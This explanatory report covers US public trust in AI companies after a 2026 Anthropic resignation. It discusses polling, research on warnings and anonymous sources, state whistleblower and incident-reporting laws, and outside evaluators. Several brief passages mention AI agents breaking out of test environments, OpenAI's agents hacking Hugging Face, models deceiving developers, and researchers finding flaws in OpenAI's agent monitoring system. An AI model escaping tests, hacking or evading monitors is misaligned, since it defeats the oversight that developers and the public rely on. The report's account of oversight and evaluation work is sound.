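
Americans had little trust in the AI industry even before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University that Semafor covered in July, 27% of US adults said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. That was down from 31% a year earlier but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%.

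Individual executives did no better. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes an August survey by CNBC and Generation Lab. More than three in four young Americans did not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% distrusted Sam Altman and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Amodei is known for warning about AI's dangers, but that evidently hadn't made young people trust him more than the other two. Some respondents may not have known who he was.

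After a month of news about insiders' fears, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 24% of adults had "a lot" of trust or "some" trust in the leaders of AI companies. Another 29% had not so much, and 45% had none at all. The difference between this 24% and Gallup's 27% doesn't show that trust fell, because Gallup asked about businesses in general, and its respondents may have been thinking of a bank's chatbot, while Quinnipiac asked about the people who run AI companies.

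Trusting a company to use AI responsibly is also different from trusting it to make decisions for everyone else. In a survey by Anthropic itself, only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against building superhuman AI, found that people ranked scientific bodies and regulators above AI companies for that job. Both organizations have a stake in the subject, but their interests differ and their results are consistent.

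Distrust of the companies doesn't mean confidence in politicians. The AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted on September 24–28, asked which party people trusted to handle AI better. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

### What changed after September?

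Polls can show a change in opinion only if they ask identical questions, because small differences in wording can change the answers a great deal. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in another YouGov poll that July, about three in four Democrats and Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Many people apparently thought the danger was possible but didn't worry about it. Comparing the first question in one year with the second in a later year would therefore show a rise of almost 30 points even if opinion hadn't changed.

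The table shows four trends that avoid this problem. They come from Quinnipiac University Poll's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026); YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*; and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

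| Subject of the question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives (Quinnipiac) | More harm: 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in late September 2026 |
| Opinion of AI (Navigator Research) | 42% favorable, 51% unfavorable in September 2026 | 46% favorable, 45% unfavorable on October 1–5 |
| Concern that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 42% of liberals, 45% of conservatives in 2023 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives in September 2026 |
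| Confidence in AI to act in the public interest (Rutgers) | 46% in late 2024 | 46% in August 2026 |

Quinnipiac's results are the most useful for judging September. The belief that AI does more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year before March 2026, then stayed about the same through a summer of security incidents and Coxon's resignation. The March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin of error for the change between the two polls is about 4.7 points. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. A dramatic shift is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

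In March, 80% of adults were concerned about AI, and in September, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The 7-point difference between these polls doesn't show a decline in concern, because people can be concerned about AI for many reasons besides extinction.

In Navigator's figures, opinion of AI went from 9 points more unfavorable than favorable to 1 point more favorable within a month. This is the opposite of what one would expect if frightening claims from insiders simply turned people against AI. But people can like AI without trusting the companies that make it, and many use chatbots every week without much regard for their makers.

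### Why polls can't isolate one resignation

Coxon's post appeared amid a lot of other news. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that data centers had become prominent in major election races and that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. President Trump was arguing against a slowdown. AI agents had also broken out of test environments over the summer. All of these could change what people think of AI companies, and a poll measures only their combined effect.

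For example, suppose two polls show trust in AI companies falling by 4 points between August and October. The data-center dispute might have lowered trust by 3 points and the security incidents by 2, while the resignation raised it by 1 because people were impressed that Anthropic's staff spoke so openly. But the resignation might also have caused the whole fall, and the polls would fit either explanation.

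Overall trust can also stay flat while groups move in opposite directions. Rutgers found that confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46% overall from late 2024 to August 2026, but fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Republicans had become the more confident party before Coxon resigned, and people may have been taking their cues from politicians.

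The same division appears in beliefs about AI's dangers. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought AI's risks were very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll on September 18–21. In YouGov's longer-term polling, concern that AI could end humanity rose by 19 points among liberals after 2023 but hardly changed among conservatives. Conservatives could read the same warnings, so the warnings alone probably don't explain the rise among liberals.

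Political scientists have a better method for studying a sudden event. If a survey happens to be under way, they can compare people interviewed just before the event with people interviewed just after it. Jordi Muñoz and colleagues explain in *Unexpected Event During Survey Design* (2020) that the two groups have to be similar and that nothing else important can happen in between. The second condition would be hard to meet here, since Coxon's colleagues and Amodei soon joined the debate in public. Even a well-timed survey would therefore measure the effect of the whole debate rather than of the resignation alone.

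### Do people think the warnings are sincere?

Pollsters often ask whether AI is dangerous, but they rarely ask whether people believe AI companies mean their warnings. The closest question comes from CBS News (2026), which asked on May 13–15 what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve by encouraging AI's use. Respondents could answer yes or no to each of four aims. 78% said the companies wanted to give themselves more power, 78% to replace human workers, 71% to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% to make tasks easier.

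Since 78% and 71% add up to 149%, at least 49% of respondents must have said yes to both power and scientific progress. So about half the public, or more, thinks AI companies have both selfish and useful aims. These answers don't show how people interpret a company's warning. A person who thinks a company wants power might hear "our model is dangerous" as a boast or as an honest admission of what the company is building.

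Polls in September found that many people believed the danger was real. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A poll covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) found that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

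Landymore (2026) wrote in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that a Politico poll showed most Americans were accepting AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. The headline goes further, because people can see a risk without being terrified. It is also unclear how much the leaders' warnings influenced people's belief in the risk. Large majorities told YouGov in 2023 that AI could threaten humanity, and people can get the idea from films, journalists or independent scientists.

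Quinnipiac's September poll offers stronger evidence that people judge a warning separately from the people who give it. In the same sample, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% of adults, and possibly many more, therefore shared a fear that many AI leaders have expressed but had little or no trust in those leaders.

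### Experiments on warnings and their sources

Researchers can avoid the problem of competing news by randomly assigning what people read. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used this method to test the common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. They studied 10,800 people across three online experiments in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits.

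The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. People seem able to take on one worry without dropping another, at least in a survey. The experiments measured answers soon after people had read a few headlines, so they can't show how years of extinction warnings affect someone with limited time to write to a legislator or give to a charity. They also didn't measure trust in whoever described the risks.

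A warning can affect what people fear without being the best way to persuade them. In a 2025 message test with 1,063 respondents, messages about extinction ranked lowest. Quinnipiac also found more concern about familiar dangers in September, when 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. Coxon and Hubinger were mainly warning about AI agents acting by themselves.

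Many insider stories rely on people the public can't identify, so it matters whether readers believe anonymous sources. Experiments mostly suggest that anonymity lowers credibility. Miglena Sternadori and Esther Thorson reported this in *Anonymous Sources Harm Credibility of All Stories* (2009), and Ivanka Pjesivac and Rachel Rui found the same pattern in the United States and China in *Anonymous Sources Hurt Credibility of News Stories Across Cultures* (2014). Ronald Smith's *Impact of Unnamed Sources on Credibility Not Certain* (2007) was less conclusive.

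These experiments used ordinary news stories, and an AI lab may be a special case. Readers who know about OpenAI's exit agreements can see why an employee would hide their name, so they might hold anonymity against the source less than usual. Testing this would require an experiment that shows readers the same claim with and without a name. Comparing Coxon's signed posts with the anonymous Axios report of November 2026 would not settle it, because the two also differed in content, timing and publisher.

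### What accusations do to trust

Accusations of a secret plan can lower trust even in institutions they don't mention. Katherine Levine Einstein and David Glick tested this in *Do I Think BLS Data Are BS?* (2015), using an accusation from the 2012 presidential campaign that the US government had manipulated its unemployment figures to help President Obama. The claim spread after Jack Welch, a former chief executive of General Electric, suggested it on Twitter.

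People who read about the accusation reported less trust in government, including in services and institutions unrelated to unemployment figures. The accusation did less damage to trust when Einstein and Glick first asked people whether they believed it. People who had read the specific claim were also less likely to say they believed it than people who hadn't. Einstein and Glick concluded that a direct question makes people scrutinize a claim they might otherwise absorb without much thought.

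If AI claims work the same way, an accusation against OpenAI could reduce trust in Anthropic, Google or the government agencies that deal with them. A survey that asks respondents whether they believe a rumor before it asks about trust could also underestimate the rumor's effect, because people scrolling through headlines aren't asked that question first. The effect may not be the same size, though, because most people have dealt with the government all their lives and know far less about AI labs.

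In *The Social Consequences of Conspiracism* (2014), Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas found that people who read arguments for conspiracy theories about the government, such as its supposed role in the death of Princess Diana, were less willing to take part in politics than people who read arguments against them. A feeling of powerlessness helped explain the difference. In a second experiment, people who read that climate change was a hoax were less willing to reduce their carbon footprint than people who read a rebuttal or nothing on the subject.

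Jolley and Douglas found a similar effect on health decisions in *The Effects of Anti-Vaccine Conspiracy Theories on Vaccination Intentions* (2014). They asked 188 people to imagine deciding whether to vaccinate a child against a made-up disease. Those who had just read claims of a vaccine conspiracy were less inclined to vaccinate. Intentions in a survey often differ from behavior, but vaccination rates fell in England after the MMR scare, so the result is at least plausible outside the laboratory.

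Powerlessness could be another serious side effect of insider warnings. A person who hears that companies are racing toward disaster, that their leaders lie about it and that no politician can be trusted may decide there is no point in doing anything. The polls don't suggest that this has happened widely. Quinnipiac found in September that 86% of adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if it slowed them down. But supporting a rule when an interviewer asks takes little effort, and it doesn't show whether people would vote or campaign for one.

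In these experiments, losing trust was a mistake, because Jolley and Douglas used unsupported theories and nobody has shown that the unemployment figures were rigged. But the accusation that OpenAI had bound its former staff to silence was true, and people who trusted the company less because of it were responding sensibly. An experiment can show that a claim lowered trust, but whether that is a harm depends on whether the claim was accurate.

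### Do failed warnings make people stop listening?

Safety advocates sometimes worry that if the dangers they warn about don't materialize, people will ignore later warnings. Weather forecasters have studied this problem with far more data than anyone has on AI. In the United States, roughly 70% of tornado warnings have been false alarms, meaning that no tornado appeared in the warning area while the warning was in effect.

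Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found evidence for the fable of the boy who cried wolf in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). After adjusting for other differences between US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a typical amount of variation between places, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

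Survey results are less consistent. Joseph Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 households for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015) and found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves when a warning came. But people's estimates of the false-alarm rate bore little relation to the actual rate and did not predict their behavior. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues asked residents of the southeastern states similar questions for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action.

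An experiment may help explain the conflict. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but participants who were told the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions. A cry-wolf effect may therefore exist but be too weak to show up in every survey, and giving people honest probabilities may reduce it.

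Warnings about AI are harder to check than weather warnings. A tornado warning covers a named area for about an hour or less, and by evening people know whether a tornado hit. With the warnings about GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview, the companies' own precautions may have prevented some of the predicted harm.

Extinction forecasts are even harder to score. Suppose one expert says there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, and another says 0.1%. The first expert thinks survival is 90% likely and the second thinks it is 99.9% likely, so survival would be only weak evidence against the first. A listener who began with equal confidence in the two should then give the first expert a 47% chance of having been right, which is little reason to stop listening to them. Survival would refute a forecast that extinction by that date was certain, but many people will say the first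 expert was wrong too.

Most listeners won't do this calculation, so it is reasonable to fear that unfulfilled warnings will make people dismiss later ones. So far, polls show no obvious sign of this. Several prominent warnings about extinction appeared in 2023 and have not come true, yet concern about the end of humanity has since grown among liberals and held steady among conservatives. Concern might have been higher without the earlier warnings, but polls can't show whether that is so.

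### The liar's dividend

Talk about fakes and manipulation can help people dismiss true reports. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the *liar's dividend*. As people learn that convincing fakes exist, someone caught doing wrong can more easily claim that real evidence is fake.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by calling true stories misinformation. They ran five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, then read a made-up response. In some versions the politician called the story misinformation, either by saying that nobody can know what is true anymore or by urging supporters to rally against dishonest opponents. Both responses won the politician more support than silence or an apology.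 They worked when participants had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen it on video. The responses did not reduce participants' general trust in the media.

False denials worked against text evidence in these experiments, and insider claims about AI are nearly always text, such as posts, articles, emails and contracts. Altman's "fake news" reply to the Orion report shows how a company might benefit, although it wasn't a pure example of a false denial, because the report was wrong about the launch date. Chief executives may gain less from such denials than politicians, who can rally loyal voters.

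Accusations of secret campaigns can have a similar effect on ordinary people's views. After X announced that Chinese accounts had posted about data centers, anyone who wanted to build one could suggest that the local opposition was foreign propaganda, although both the accounts and the opposition were real. When Build American AI admitted that a vendor had run fake accounts, people who fear AI gained an excuse to treat any stranger who disagreed with them online as a paid actor.

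Even accurate corrections can make people doubt true information. *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (Hoes et al., 2024) reports experiments testing fact-checks, tips on spotting false news, and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe false statements, but also less likely to believe true ones. A journalist who debunks a rumor about an AI lab may therefore leave some readers more doubtful of the next whistleblower, even if that person is right.

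### Company, speaker and warning

Trust in AI companies is low, and among young adults it was falling sharply before September 2026. Insider stories are a plausible cause, because an accusation can lower trust in an institution and in others like it. But people also blame the companies for lost jobs, higher electricity bills and security failures, and no poll has separated these causes. There is no good evidence that Coxon's resignation destroyed public trust in the labs or that it had no effect.

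Much less is known about trust in the insiders themselves. Pollsters ask about Altman and Amodei by name, but seldom about employees who resign or speak anonymously. The newspaper experiments suggest that a named insider will usually seem more credible than an unnamed one saying the same thing. They don't show whether the public trusts insiders more if they gave up shares, or whether it dismisses all AI employees as salespeople.

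The evidence is best for warnings of catastrophe. People who read headlines about catastrophe become more concerned about it, and many Americans share that concern while distrusting the executives who voice it. A company that loses the public's trust can therefore still persuade people that its technology is dangerous. It will probably have more trouble persuading them that its safeguards work, because that claim depends on the company's competence and honesty.

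The research lacks an experiment that measures all three kinds of trust at once. Researchers could randomly give people a real insider warning, the same warning without the insider's name, the warning followed by the company's denial, or an unrelated article about AI. They would then ask separately whether participants trust the company, whether they think the insider is honest and well informed, and how likely they think the danger is. A second survey some weeks later, after some participants had learned that part of the warning was true or false, would also test the cry-wolf effect.

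Such a study would have to be large because the effects may be small. If 24% of people trust the company to begin with, researchers would need about 3,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 3 percentage points. The four groups would total about 12,000 people, fewer than Schiff and colleagues recruited to study politicians' denials.

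## How have they affected AI rules, and what official checks exist?

A claim that barely changes public opinion can still affect the law if it reaches the right legislators, regulators or judges. It may push officials to act sooner, discredit the people asking for a rule, or help opponents block one. It is usually hard to show that the claim changed the outcome, because politicians hear many arguments and rarely say which one persuaded them.

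### The rumor that SB 1047 would jail developers

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan. Earlier versions also required them to submit the plan under penalty of perjury, so a developer who deliberately lied in it could in principle have gone to jail.

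Opponents presented this as a much broader threat. In a letter organized by the startup accelerator Y Combinator, dozens of founders claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, called this flatly untrue. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that a person commits perjury in California only by stating something they know is false. The founders had left out that condition. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener published a letter saying that "good faith mistakes are not perjury" in response to what he called "inaccurate, inflammatory" statements.

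Unlike most claims about secret models, this one was easy to check, since anyone could read the bill. But most people don't read bills and rely on someone they trust to have done so. Lovely describes how other disputed claims gained authority this way. Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi approvingly cited objections from the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and several members of Congress. OpenAI then cited the opposition of Pelosi and those members as a reason to veto the bill. Lovely calls Li's claims false, but Brookings was less sure about one of them. Li had said a required "kill switch" would end open-source AI, and the bill's wording at the time was inconsistent about whether the switch had to work on copies outside the developer's control.

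In August the legislature replaced the perjury penalty with ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Brookings thought misrepresentations had influenced the final amendments. That is plausible, but Brookings quoted no legislator who changed the clause because of the rumor. Some people also had the sounder objection that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause. But the amendment Brookings considered most significant came from a request by Anthropic. It let the state's attorney general sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already happened.

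Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The perjury penalty was gone by then, and Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, mentioned neither jail nor perjury. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His objection about smaller models suggests he did not think the bill would send startup founders to jail. Readers could still easily conclude that the rumor led to the veto, because Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, recounts the two together.

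Newsom also worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", so the industry's wider campaign may have influenced him. Senator Wiener complained in a statement that the governor had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Governors can omit their real reasons from a veto message, so only records such as staff memos could show whether the rumor played a part. On the public evidence, the rumor probably helped change one clause, but only the timing connects it to the veto.

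### What followed the warnings of September 2026

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and governments took several steps on AI that autumn, but some of the most important rules were already in place. California had passed its AI safety law, SB 53, a year earlier. New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois had adopted its own law in July 2026.

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI had also begun before Coxon resigned. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the investigation began that summer and that the agency reportedly demanded documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. In late October, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Public alarm may have encouraged the agency to press harder, but it cannot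 have started the investigation.

METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on September 30. According to METR, the testimony covered the Hugging Face hack, wider patterns in the risks from AI agents, and how to anticipate future incidents. The hack was documented, so senators would have had a reason to ask about it even if nobody had resigned.

In Britain, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His warning resembled Coxon's, but he could have heard the same argument from many others. He also indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*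 (2026). So far the British government has responded with a speech, a new Cabinet committee and a diplomatic plan, but no new law.

The link between warnings and action is clearest in a lawsuit. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cited company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. The plaintiffs made the connection themselves, but the warnings came from executives, not from employees who had resigned.

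American courts generally allow plaintiffs to use a defendant's own statements as evidence, so an executive's public warning is more useful to plaintiffs than an anonymous employee's remark to Axios. The warning can help show that a company knew of a risk. But it can't show how large the risk is, or that California's laws against unfair business practices, on which the suit relies, forbid building a dangerous model.

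### Blaming China for opposition to data centers

Politicians can also use an unproven claim to discredit people who want stricter rules. On June 4, 2026, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues asked the FBI's director and the president's science advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns against American AI. They wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" that such campaigns exist, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026).

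They relied on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, and Power the Future, a right-leaning advocacy group. *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) found that these reports described funding ties, similar messages and shared ideology, but did not establish direct coordination between a foreign government and any particular American campaign. The best public evidence of a covert Chinese operation came out six days after the letter, in an OpenAI report on fake accounts with little visible reach.

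The claim became firmer as people repeated it. Guthrie said that entities backed by the Chinese Communist Party "may be attempting to influence" decisions about data centers, although in the same statement he asked who was paying for "the disinformation campaign". TechNet, a technology industry association, then welcomed the request and said there was "compelling evidence" that foreign actors were behind coordinated efforts to create opposition.

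More requests followed. *Cotton to DOJ* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, announced that he had asked the Justice Department to investigate. Six House members did the same on July 21, in a letter published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026) that cited OpenAI's report and two from the Bitcoin Policy Institute. In September, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reported that two House Republicans had accused China of exploiting tax-exempt nonprofits, and that lawmakers wanted tax authorities to look into the funding. On December 3, Pat Fallon, who had signed the July letter, asked the Justice Department about opposition to a $5 billion project in Maryland, according to *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links* (Zimmermann, 2026).

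An official letter requesting an investigation is not a finding, so several such letters do not necessarily add to the evidence. At least two of these letters also drew on the same think tank, so they are not independent.

There is little sign that the accusation slowed the restrictions it targeted. President Trump said he was "not worried about it". At least two counties in Guthrie's Kentucky district passed one-year moratoriums on data centers, and a third county rejected a project after 3,000 people signed a petition, according to E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home*. The Next Web reported more than 500 moratoriums nationwide by August.

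Texas Governor Greg Abbott accepted that China was trying to influence the debate but denied that this was why he froze construction. He also cited demand for power at five times what the state could supply. His denial alone is weak evidence, because a governor would be unlikely to admit that foreign propaganda had swayed him. But outsiders can check the power shortage, and it gave him an adequate reason to act.

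Records could answer one question in the July letter. Rep. Gooden's office asked whether any of the groups should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign clients to disclose it. Contracts and payments could show whether a group worked for such a client, but the fact that it shares China's dislike of American data centers would not.

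### How a warning becomes an official record

The Right to Warn signatories complained in 2024 that whistleblower law mainly concerned illegal acts, while many dangers from AI were still legal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fixes that. Its whistleblower chapter, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, concerns "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

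Protection under SB 53 depends on the person's job. "Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Other employees are protected when they report violations of SB 53's requirements. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it is unclear exactly who counts as covered, and the law applies only to people whose employment contracts are under California law.

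SB 53 protects covered employees who report a problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it, but it does not protect a post on X or a conversation with a reporter. The law's rule on catastrophic risks probably would not have protected Coxon, because he trained models and published his warning on X. Hubinger's job fits the definition of a covered employee better, but he also wrote in public.

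Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Officers and directors receive quarterly summaries of the reports, unless they are accused of wrongdoing, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and employees can sue over retaliation.

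Lawyers disagree about what those employees could win. Greenberg Traurig says they can pursue damages for any harm they suffer. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the law lacks compensatory and punitive damages, and predicts long, expensive litigation. That uncertainty could be a good reason for someone with millions of dollars in equity at stake to stay quiet.

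Under SB 53, developers must also notify California's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

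| Route | Who reports | What they may or must report | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, employee reports | Covered employees; other employees for violations of SB 53 | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company | Anonymized summaries |
| California, incident reports | Frontier developers; members of the public can also report | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized annual summaries from 2027 |
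| New York | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports on AI safety from 2028 |
| European Union | People with a work connection to a model's provider | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | The EU's AI Office | No routine publication of individual reports |

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists four kinds of incident, but the definition leaves gaps. Theft of a model and loss of control over one count only if someone dies or is injured. The other two kinds are a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so a similar hack might not qualify. The public could then still depend on the company, an insider or outside researchers to hear about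 it.

California exempts both incident reports and covered employees' reports from its Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them with a records request. Officials may share the reports with lawmakers, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack.

Secrecy may encourage people to report, and a confidential record still has some value because it shows what someone said and when, before anyone knows the outcome. If a disaster followed, investigators could establish who had received a warning, as lawyers did with Merck's internal memo about Vioxx. Until then, an outsider who reads an anonymized summary may be unable to tell whether it describes the incident in a rumor or a different one.

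New York's law became closer to California's before it was final. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she signed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to Davis Polk, all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and disclose incidents, and large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework. The original proposal would have barred companies from firing employees who flag risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final act omits this protection, so employees in New York depend on the state's general whistleblower law.

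Illinois is also the first state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will take place whether or not an insider comes forward, and auditors can ask for test logs that employees are not allowed to publish.

The EU's AI Office has run an online reporting channel since November 2025, and people can use it anonymously. The EU's general whistleblower directive has protected reports about breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. It therefore gives broader protection than SB 53 to someone who has already tried the official route.

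The United States has no equivalent national law for AI. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, who had taken up David Graham's complaints about the FDA two decades earlier, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to federal officials, Congress or their superiors, and would bar companies from making them sign those rights away. Congress had not passed such a law when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch wrote about the subject in 2026.

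### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies can also let outsiders check secret claims against the evidence. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

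These evaluators are most convincing when they can demonstrate a result, because then nobody has to rely on an opinion about what is possible. METR says that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get around the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its working systems, but that METR has not verified this.

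Many insiders fear that AI is speeding up its own development, but this is harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt so far. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

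They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The gap might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

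Readers cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, since the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which rivals could use. But a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason, and the public can't check the explanation against the redacted material.

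METR did keep the right to publish its main conclusions freely, reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Its assessment included a table of what it could and could not discuss, so outsiders know roughly what was withheld. OpenAI's old exit agreements, by contrast, had barred former staff from admitting that the agreements existed, so outsiders didn't know that anything was missing.

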